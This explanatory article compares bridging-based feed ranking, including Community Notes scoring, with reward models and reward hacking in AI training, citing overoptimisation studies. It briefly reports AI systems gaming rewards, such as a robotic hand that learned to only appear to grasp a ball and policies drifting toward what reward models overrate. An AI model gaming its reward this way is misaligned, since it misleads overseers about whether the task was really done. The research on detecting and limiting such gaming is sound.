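# Does requiring several different signals make a reward harder to game? Diverse engagement in ranking and its counterpart in reward models

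## What do feed ranking and reward models have in common?

A social media feed is a list of posts that software has selected from a very large supply and ranked for one user. The ranking largely determines what that user reads. A reward model does a similar job in AI development. It scores an answer to a given question, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers it has written.

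Designers of feed ranking systems and reward models want posts or answers to have a target quality, such as being informative or honest, that they cannot measure directly. They instead use a signal, or proxy, which is a number that tends to rise with the target quality, such as a count of likes or a reward model's score. Using the signal to decide which posts get attention or which answers a chatbot learns to give creates an incentive to raise it by whatever means work. Raising the signal without raising the target quality is gaming, which AI researchers also call reward hacking.

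Some platforms try to make their rankings harder to game by ranking an item higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This is the most common form of bridging-based ranking. AI researchers have tried something that looks similar, scoring each answer with several reward models (an ensemble) instead of one. Whether the two methods work for the same reason depends on how each produces its score.

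### Ranking by engagement

Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching for a minute. Most large platforms sort their feeds mainly by the engagement they expect each post to draw, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces this process through the public code of X, formerly Twitter. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and machine-learning models predict how the user would engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are stale, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

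Sorting needs a single number per post. The usual way to get one is to multiply each predicted probability by a weight and add up the results. Twitter published its weights in 2023, the first major platform to do so, as Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the main terms:

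score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

A post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a retweet and a 20% chance of a like gets 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42 from these terms. Platforms set the weights by judging what each reaction is worth, and they change them often. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the set it published in August 2026.

Predicted engagement is useful for some purposes. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. But time spent is a business goal that is only loosely linked to quality. Many of the workshop's participants had found negative correlations between engagement and their own quality scores in some cases, large enough to cause real problems in ranking. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis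 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the new order had no correlation with the engagement order.

Creators adapt to what a ranking rewards. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) describes a loop in which sensational and divisive posts attract engagement, the ranking gives them more attention, and anyone who wants money, status or power then has a reason to make more of them. Ovadya writes that YouTube encouraged longer videos when it changed its main goal in 2012 from the number of views to the time people spent watching. On Facebook in 2019, administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black,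 Christian and Native American audiences. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

None of this requires knowing the formula. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's public code depends on models, lists or settings that the company has not released, so reading the code is not enough to work out a post's score. Creators rely on experience and on theories that circulate among them, and even a wrong theory about the algorithm can change what they post. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators believed that provocative material does better and adjusted what they made. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), creators described pinning an offensive comment to the top of their own page for public shaming, partly because they hoped the resulting quarrel would get them promoted.

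### Training and using a reward model

A reward model starts from comparisons. Labellers, who may be people or other AI models, see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then fit a model that assigns each answer a score r, usually on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

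P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a labeller prefers A is one half. It rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible. The trained model can then score answers that no labeller has seen, which makes it useful but also opens it to gaming.

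Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning they adjust the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to choose the policy π that maximises

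E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the question, y is the policy's answer and π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving.

In best-of-K selection, the developer generates K answers, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring answer likewise tends to be one that the reward model has overrated, and a larger K gives more chances of finding such an answer.

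### Goodhart's law and the gold reward model

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For some years, researchers had observed the law in reward models but had not measured it, because it was too expensive to have people judge answers repeatedly as optimisation went on.

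In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgement by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-K selection, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

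The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and turned down. The region past the turn is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-K selection followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. The researchers chose the best-of-K formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher, and more comparison data helped too. The KL penalty did not help in this setup: it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without leading to a better one.

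Random error alone would not produce the downturn. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then still brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track the gold score. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will lengthen answers well past the point where that holds. They had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments. YouTube's creators came to make longer videos in much the same way.

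Later work has narrowed down when true reward changes direction. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-K selection, given some regularity conditions, true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially as the proxy's errors get larger and as the KL penalty gets weaker. More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the best attainable gold score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term by about 40%. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same kind of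 curve to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, so the effect doesn't require a separate reward model.

### How far the parallel goes

| | Feed ranking | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produces the items | Creators | The policy |
| Signal | Predicted engagement | Reward score |
| What a high signal brings | Attention, and through it money or status | Selection, or reinforcement in training |
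| Possible source of further signals | Other audience groups | Other reward models |

Feed ranking and reward models also share two sources of error. A like on a feed and a labeller's choice in AI training are both imperfect evidence of quality, and the platform and the reward model predict them imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model experiment covers only the prediction error, because the gold model defines what counts as good. For the other error, they point to an earlier case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted the labellers' approval would still have given this behaviour a high score.

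Creators and policies search differently, however. Creators are many people with their own aims, and they see a few numbers after each post. A policy gets a score for each of the many answers it tries, and it can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates without any intention to deceive. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves they reported might not hold for models that could.

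### What "several signals" can mean

People use "several different signals" to describe arrangements that have little in common. One is approval from many people with different views. Ovadya gives the example of a population with two parties and a few posts. An engagement ranking for a member of one party follows that party's tastes, while a bridging-based ranking puts first the only post that members of both parties liked. The signals here are all the same kind of reaction, but they come from people with different views.

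A developer may train an ensemble of five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting point. The models will disagree about some answers, but they all learned from the same labellers' choices, so any mistake in those choices affects all five.

A designer can also combine different kinds of measures. Facebook has used professional raters' scores alongside the volume of a website's organic traffic, and several platforms survey random samples of users about individual posts. AI training might similarly pair a reward model with a program that checks whether code runs. Combining such measures is attractive because they can fail for unrelated reasons. The protection each arrangement gives depends on how often its signals make the same mistake on the same item.

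How the designer combines the signals matters just as much. X's formula already contains many signals, but it adds them up. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 54% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.27, and so does a post with a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a like. Enough of one reaction makes up for the absence of another, and changing the weights changes only how much is enough. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. A designer can instead require every signal, for instance by taking the lowest score or by multiplying the scores so that any zero makes the total zero. One of Li and Gao's rules multiplies predicted replies and quotes, which take some effort, by a factor that grows with predicted likes and retweets. Under this rule, a post with no predicted replies or quotes scores zero, however many likes it is predicted to get.

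They compared such rules in a simulation of X's ranking, calibrated on about 40 million posts from the 2024 American election campaign. Retuning the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage that the additive score gives to links from low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Rules that required the more effortful reactions reduced it substantially. However, the simulation did not include the ways real authors would adapt to the rules. The creators who pin an insult to start a quarrel already get many typed replies, so a rule that requires replies would benefit them.

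## How is approval from varied audiences turned into a score?

An engagement score counts a reply the same whether it comes from an admirer or an opponent. A diverse-approval score requires data on whether each person approved of the item and which side that person usually takes. A designer can then work out how each side received the item and choose a rule for combining their responses.

Suppose the same 100 people rate two items, and 90 of them are from one side and 10 from the other. All 90 approve of item A and all 10 reject it. Item B is approved by 80% of each side, or 72 people and 8 people. If every rater counts equally, A wins by 0.9 to 0.8, because the larger side almost entirely decides the result.

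### Combining the approval rates of groups

The simplest remedy is to score each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, call this maximin diverse approval, and other researchers call it max-min. If a(g) is the share of group g that approves of the item, then

minimum score = the smallest a(g) across all groups

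If the score is the lowest approval rate in any group, A scores 0 and B scores 0.8. Group size no longer matters, so a majority cannot outvote a minority. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used this rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024 because they expected unequal numbers from the different sides and wanted each side to have an equal say. The lowest rate is often not far below the overall one. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), 78% of American participants supported a set of guidelines on how AI assistants should discuss vaccines, as did 72% of the least favourable demographic group.

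A designer can also multiply the approval rates. Polis, a program for large public consultations, does this with votes that participants cast on each other's comments. Its score, group-aware consensus, is

product score = a(1) × a(2) × … × a(G)

where G is the number of groups. A again scores 0, and B scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The researchers behind *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used this score to choose principles for training a chatbot. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on statements, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in an existing list of principles from Anthropic, and this put the cut-off at 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement needed about 85% approval in each, or full approval in one and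 72% in the other. Item B would have missed the cut. It would do worse still with more groups, since 80% approval in each of five groups gives a product of only 0.33.

Between the minimum and a plain average of the groups lies the softened minimum. Revel and colleagues cite *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* as a project that used a version of it. One common way to write it is as a weighted average in which less favourable groups get more weight:

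softened minimum = Σ a(g) · exp(−k · a(g)) / Σ exp(−k · a(g))

With k = 0 this is the plain average of the group rates, and as k grows it approaches the strict minimum. Another item, C, shows how the rules differ. All 90 raters on the larger side approve it, as do 7 of the 10 on the smaller side.

| Score | A (100% and 0%) | B (80% and 80%) | C (100% and 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all raters | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
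| Minimum | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Softened minimum, k = 5 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Softened minimum, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

All the group-based scores rank B above A, but they differ on where C ranks. The product lets complete approval from one group make up for weaker approval from the other. The minimum doesn't allow this, but it also leaves out every group except the least favourable one. The softened minimum can produce either result, depending on k.

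### The Community Notes model

All these rules need to know who belongs to which group. Community Notes, a feature of X that began under the name Birdwatch, does without that information. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that uses the ratings alone to estimate both how helpful a note is and where its raters stand. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

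predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

The global mean μ reflects how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful. The rater intercept i(u) is high for a generous rater. The positions f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on one line, and raters who judge notes alike get similar positions. The product f(u) × f(n) is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept i(n) is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared outlook explains, and X uses it as the note's score.

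The technique, called matrix factorisation, approximates a huge, mostly empty table of ratings using a few numbers for each rater and each note. Recommender systems use it to predict what a particular user will like, while Community Notes uses it to estimate personal taste and exclude it from a note's score.

Suppose that the larger side in the example sits at −0.5 and the smaller side at +0.5, and that μ and the rater intercepts are zero. The predicted rating is then a straight line across the rater positions. The note intercept is the line's height at position 0, and the note position is its slope. For item A, the line passes through 1 at −0.5 and 0 at +0.5, so the intercept is 0.5 and the note position is −1. For item B, the line is flat at 0.8, so the intercept is 0.8 and the note position is 0, which again ranks B above A.

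If only one side has rated a note, however, the ratings do not determine the line. Suppose that only the 90 admirers of item A had rated it. An intercept of 1 with a position of 0 would fit their ratings perfectly, and so would an intercept of 0 with a position of −2. The model chooses between such fits through its penalties (regularisation), which make large values costly. It minimises

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i(u)² + i(n)²) + 0.03 × (f(u)² + f(n)²)

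with the penalties applied across all raters and notes. An intercept costs five times as much as a position of the same size, so the model explains what it can by position first. Of all the perfect fits to the 90 admirers' ratings, the one with the lowest penalty has an intercept of 0.44 and a position of −1.11. With equal penalties the intercept would have been 0.80. Approval from the other side changes this, because the position term cannot raise the prediction on both sides at once. If raters at +0.5 approve as well, only a high intercept fits.

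Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note publicly at an intercept of 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below is labeled "not helpful", and anything in between needs more ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes further conditions that X now applies. The most important here is that the note's position must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Item A shows why the intercept alone is not enough. With two equally distant sides and no penalties, the intercept is the average of the two approval rates, so A's 0.5 passes the threshold even though one side rejected it unanimously. The note's position in this example equals the difference between the two rates, so the position condition rules out any note on which the sides differ by 50 percentage points or more.

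With the penalties at the strength Laprevotte calculates for the current system, and with the raters' positions held fixed, A gets an intercept of 0.46 and a position of −0.99, while B gets 0.65 and −0.22. B's intercept drops because 90 of its 100 raters are on one side, and the position term, which is penalized less, accounts for part of their support. B still meets both conditions, and A still fails the one on position.

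An extra approval can lower an item's fitted score, which cannot happen with the minimum or the product. Laprevotte shows this in Community Notes. If the model already predicted a rating of 0.7 from a generous rater who shares the note's outlook, a "helpful" from that person adds only 0.3 of unexplained support. That is below the average of 0.40 the note needs, so the rating moves it further from being published.

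### Which groups, and how many lines of disagreement?

In the peacebuilding project and in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, the designers chose the groups in advance, using traits such as nationality, age, religion or party. This makes the result easy to explain, but it requires personal data and a correct guess about which divisions matter. Learning the groups from behaviour avoids both requirements. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map based on their votes and divides them into two to five clusters. Community Notes places people on a continuous scale instead of dividing them into groups. Meta runs a similar system, which publishes a note only if people who disagreed in their past ratings agree on it, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

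Learned groups reflect whatever people disagree about. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) lists as an open problem how to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. The choice of groups also affects which comments score highest. Revel and colleagues warn that a score based on left and right could favour moderate comments and leave people with stronger views unrepresented.

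Wojcik and colleagues used a single dimension because their data were sparse and a second barely improved the predictions. They expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. X still uses one, although Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found strong evidence for a second after refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings. On ratings kept out of the fit, a second dimension reduced the typical prediction error from 0.309 to 0.290, and a third reduced it only to 0.289. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. The second does seem to reflect a lasting outlook, because rater positions learned from eight other topics helped to predict how the same people rated notes about COVID and Ukraine.

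X seldom publishes notes that unite left and right but divide people along the second dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second dimension and only 11.7% of those most divisive on it. Switching to a two-dimensional model would not by itself lead X to publish more of these divisive notes, because their intercepts are low under both models, and some may be less helpful. The designer would have to decide whether a note must win agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more lenient.

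### Groups with few raters

A score that depends on every group is only as reliable as the estimated approval rate of its smallest group. If the true approval rate is 80%, a sample of 90 raters typically misses it by about 4 percentage points and a sample of 10 by about 13. Taking the minimum across groups makes the error worse as the number of groups grows, because it selects the lowest estimate. With ten groups of 10 raters, all with a true approval rate of 80%, there is a 72% chance that at least one group shows 60% or less. Konya and colleagues worried that a wrong estimate for one demographic subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide, so they also accepted statements that scored well under the Community Notes model, even if the minimum had ruled them out.

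Community Notes requires a higher average rating from notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note intercept is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. To reach the threshold, a note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76 after subtracting what the raters' generosity and positions explain, while a note with 100 ratings needs 0.44. This makes it harder for a note to pass on a few high early ratings, but it also holds back notes that never receive many ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the intercept threshold. About a third of them would eventually pass if further ratings resembled those they already had. Many will never get those ratings, since 44% of the older notes in that third received none from qualified raters after the first day.

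Small language communities are at a particular disadvantage. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters accounts for the gap.

Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with past decisions instead of a fixed threshold. A note would qualify if, on each side, it had at least as much support, at least as many raters and no more opposition than five notes that X had already published. It would also need a minimum amount of total support, among other safeguards. When Laprevotte replayed the rule on X's data, the notes that both systems published qualified a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule.

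### Observed and predicted approval

Another way to handle the shortage of votes is to predict the missing ones. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* cast an average of 34 votes each, far fewer than the number of statements. Konya and colleagues faced the same problem and used a statistical model to infer how each participant would have voted on the statements they had not seen, so the minimum scores were partly predictions. Laprevotte also describes a proposal to merge several notes on a post into a "supernote" and score it with a model trained to predict helpfulness. A language model could also estimate each group's reaction from the text alone, before anyone has voted.

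AI can also write the items while the approval still comes from people. X has allowed AI systems to submit notes since July 2025, and human raters assess them the same way as any other note.

A model that predicts a group's approval is in effect a reward model for that group, with the same kinds of errors. If a single language model predicts the reactions of both sides and overestimates how much people approve of confident prose, both predicted approval rates will be too high for a confidently written item. The lower of the two will therefore be too high as well, even though the score appears to combine two independent audiences.

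## Is content that varied audiences approve of better?

Requiring approval from several groups makes sense only if that approval correlates with target quality. Researchers have tested this by comparing diverse approval with measurable proxies for target quality. Different studies have used the tone of comments, experts' ratings of news sites, whether readers stopped believing a misleading claim, and how warmly readers felt towards the other political party. An item can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a study's result can depend on which one it uses.

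### What platforms found in their own data

Platforms hold far more data on this question than outside researchers do. The best public summary is Cunningham and colleagues' write-up of a workshop where 18 people from industry and academia spent eight hours refining a list of propositions. One proposition was that an item's quality often rises with the diversity of the people who engage with it. Some platforms had built measures of that diversity, and participants commonly saw a positive correlation between these measures and their quality scores.

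"Quality" here meant any score that runs clearly from bad to good and is the same for every viewer. It could reflect how informative or toxic a post was, or whether the account had copied it from elsewhere. Some scores came from paid raters, and others from trained models or simple rules. Facebook also used a "broad trust" score, which itself measured the diversity of engagement, so a correlation between diversity and that score would partly follow from how the score was defined.

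The main public evidence from a platform's ordinary discussions is a 2020 internal Facebook study of comment ranking. Cunningham and colleagues quote its conclusion that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to have "much higher quality" than content engaging a politically uniform one. The indicators of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more friendly, helpful and respectful language. These indicators measure civility more than accuracy, so a courteous comment containing a false claim could have scored well.

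Correlations measured on a live feed can also mislead, because the ranking has already selected the posts. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about engagement and quality, and it also applies to diverse engagement. Suppose a feed shows a post only if its predicted engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. Partisan posts score 8 for engagement and broadly appealing posts score 5, while quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups. A partisan post then needs a quality score of only 2 to appear, while a broadly appealing one needs 5. The partisan posts that users see average 6 for quality and the broadly appealing ones average 7.5, even though average quality was the same in both groups before ranking.

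### News sites with mixed audiences

Outside researchers can avoid that problem by using data from beyond the feed. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2022) combined the web browsing and self-reported party leanings of 6,890 Americans with reliability scores for 3,765 news sources. The scores came from NewsGuard, whose trained reviewers rate a site's journalistic standards from 0 to 100. Popularity was almost useless as a guide to reliability, with a correlation of 0.03 between a site's NewsGuard score and its number of visitors (on a logarithmic scale).

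Audience diversity did better. Bhadani and colleagues placed each visitor on a seven-point scale running from one party to the other and measured diversity as the variance of these positions. With the audience's average position held constant, the correlation between diversity and reliability was 0.38, so diversity accounted for about 14% of the remaining variation in reliability scores. The correlation fell to 0.22 when each visit counted separately, which gives frequent visitors more weight.

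Variance is an odd measure of broad appeal, however. A site with half its visitors at each end of the scale gets the maximum variance of 9, while a site that only independents visit gets 0. Variance is also low for any site whose visitors are all near one end, so low diversity may only indicate an extreme audience.

Politically extreme news domains tend to be of lower quality. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025) examined 1,231 popular news domains, using a quality score that combines six sets of expert ratings. They placed each domain politically by the party leanings of the Twitter users who shared its links. The correlation between a domain's distance from the political centre and its quality was −0.48. Bhadani and colleagues tested how much of their own result this could explain by holding audience extremity constant. The correlation between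 diversity and reliability dropped to 0.26, or about 7% of the remaining variation, so diversity adds some information beyond moderation, but not much.

Audience diversity was also more strongly associated with reliability on sites with Republican audiences. On sites whose average visitor was a Republican, one standard deviation more diversity went with 13.1 more NewsGuard points. On sites whose average visitor was a Democrat, it went with only 2.8 more, or 0.7 when each visit counted separately, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The least reliable sites in the data were concentrated among those with largely Republican audiences, so a diversity signal had the most to detect there. A platform using one rule for all sites would get much more help from it on sites with Republican audiences than on sites with Democratic ones.

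Bhadani and colleagues then added audience diversity to a standard recommender system, which predicts the sites people will visit from the behaviour of people with similar habits. This made the top-ranked sites more trustworthy, by NewsGuard's scores, than those ranked by the standard system, by overall popularity or by the users' own visits. The predictions of visits were slightly less accurate. The test only reordered sites that each person had visited, so it could not show whether people would accept new ones.

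All of this concerns visits, which are weaker evidence than approval because people visit sites they dislike, sometimes to complain about them. The ratings also describe whole sites rather than individual articles, and a reliable newspaper can publish a poor article that people in both parties read.

### Notes that help people who disagree

Community Notes allows a more direct comparison because its raters judge individual notes. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the bridging model against an earlier rule that weighted all raters equally, whatever their outlook, and accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Both rules relied on the same system of volunteers, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of requiring diverse approval.

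In December 2021, they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not Community Notes volunteers and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and another saw it with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. The third group also saw the tweet with the note, but rated how helpful the note was. The study thus measured a note's quality by how much it reduced belief in the claim and by how helpful readers found it.

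People who saw a note chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%, no better than the average for all notes in the survey. Readers also found the bridging model's notes more helpful than the baseline notes, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The model had no data on party affiliation, so the larger gain among Republicans suggests that its learned positions partly reflected real political differences.

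The true advantage may well be smaller than 41 against 22. The December survey covered only 38 notes, and each rule had selected only some of them, so a few unusually persuasive notes could have skewed the result despite the thousands of respondents. Wojcik and colleagues also used this survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, so the winner's curse applies here too.

A second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, found a reduction of about 26% for the chosen model. It had no baseline rule for comparison. It also included notes that scored below the threshold for public display, which may explain some of the drop. Overall, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, as did nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans.

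The belief measure counts a note as informative if readers become less likely to agree with the tweet, which is an improvement only when the tweet is wrong. A persuasive but mistaken note on an accurate tweet would get the same credit. Wojcik and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect when they asked whether the tweet was "accurate" instead of whether respondents agreed with its claim. They suspect that some people accept a factual correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

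Twitter later ran an experiment during ordinary use of the site, in which users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts. This shows that notes can affect sharing, but because the control group saw no notes, the experiment could not establish whether the bridging model chose better ones.

### Controversial topics and accurate beliefs

A score for notes compares items that all do the same job, but a feed mixes election news with recipes and sports results, and people agree much more easily on some subjects than on others. Suppose the best article about abortion wins approval from 60% of one party and 50% of the other, while an ordinary article about gardening wins 80% from both. If the feed ranks articles by their lowest approval rate in either party, the gardening article wins, 80% to 50%. Other gardening articles with similar approval would also rank above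 the best one on abortion.

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, found this effect in data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links, consistent with Bhadani and colleagues' findings, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account when a ranking covers many subjects. One way would be to compare the abortion article only with other articles about abortion.

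The two findings may be connected. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of the most engaging Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation. If poor sources are especially common among links on divisive subjects, ranking those subjects lower will improve the average quality of sources near the top. This would happen even if diverse approval did not separate good articles from bad ones on the same subject. A designer who wants a better-informed public would need it to do that too, because people still need information about elections.

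Posts that people like can also leave them with less accurate beliefs. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared several rankings in a preregistered experiment (one whose hypotheses were recorded in advance). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 people first rated 72 posts, and another 1,000 then saw feeds of three posts each. Ranking by personalised engagement produced more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking in the experiment, although participants liked the posts it selected.

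Burton and colleagues expected bridging to increase consensus and a different method, "intelligence-based ranking", to increase accuracy, and they found partial support for both hypotheses. Bridging improved on engagement-based ranking, but the researchers' best candidate for producing accurate beliefs was a ranking designed for accuracy. Three posts are also far fewer than the hundreds a person sees in a real feed over several weeks.

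### A six-month test in real feeds

Facebook and X had both used bridging by 2023, but not in their main feeds (Thorburn and Ovadya, 2023, *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides*). In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested it in main feeds without the platforms' help, using a browser extension that intercepted posts before they reached the screen. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer to keep their usual feeds or see one of five new rankings. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election.

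The main outcome was affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each. Across all five rankings, the combined index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The gap in warmth averaged about 40 points and fell by about 1.5, though this fall was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point fall with a long-term increase of about 0.6 points a year in the United States.

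This pooled result is weak evidence about diverse approval, because only one of the five rankings used it. The two rankings with "Bridging" in their names scored the language of posts and comments for features such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Challenging Stereotypes inserted posts that contradicted common beliefs about each party, and Add News inserted posts from established news organisations.

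| Ranking | Polarisation index, in standard deviations (standard error) | Time on X, minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017) | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 (0.017) | +0.19 |

Diverse Approval, with 1,433 users, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, so the true effect could be as beneficial as the best estimates in the table, or slightly harmful. The experiment is too imprecise to show that this ranking was worse than the others. It also found no significant effect of Diverse Approval on participants' knowledge of recent news, the outcome closest to accuracy.

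The reduction in time on X was clearer. Half a minute is about a sixth of the three minutes a day these users averaged on the site, and they also liked, shared and replied less there. Time on Facebook and Reddit hardly changed. People may have spent less time on X because the ranking replaced political posts from their own feeds with posts from a common pool, so they lost material they had chosen to follow. But Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts, though fewer, and time on X rose. The paper's subtitle, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, does not describe the Diverse Approval group.

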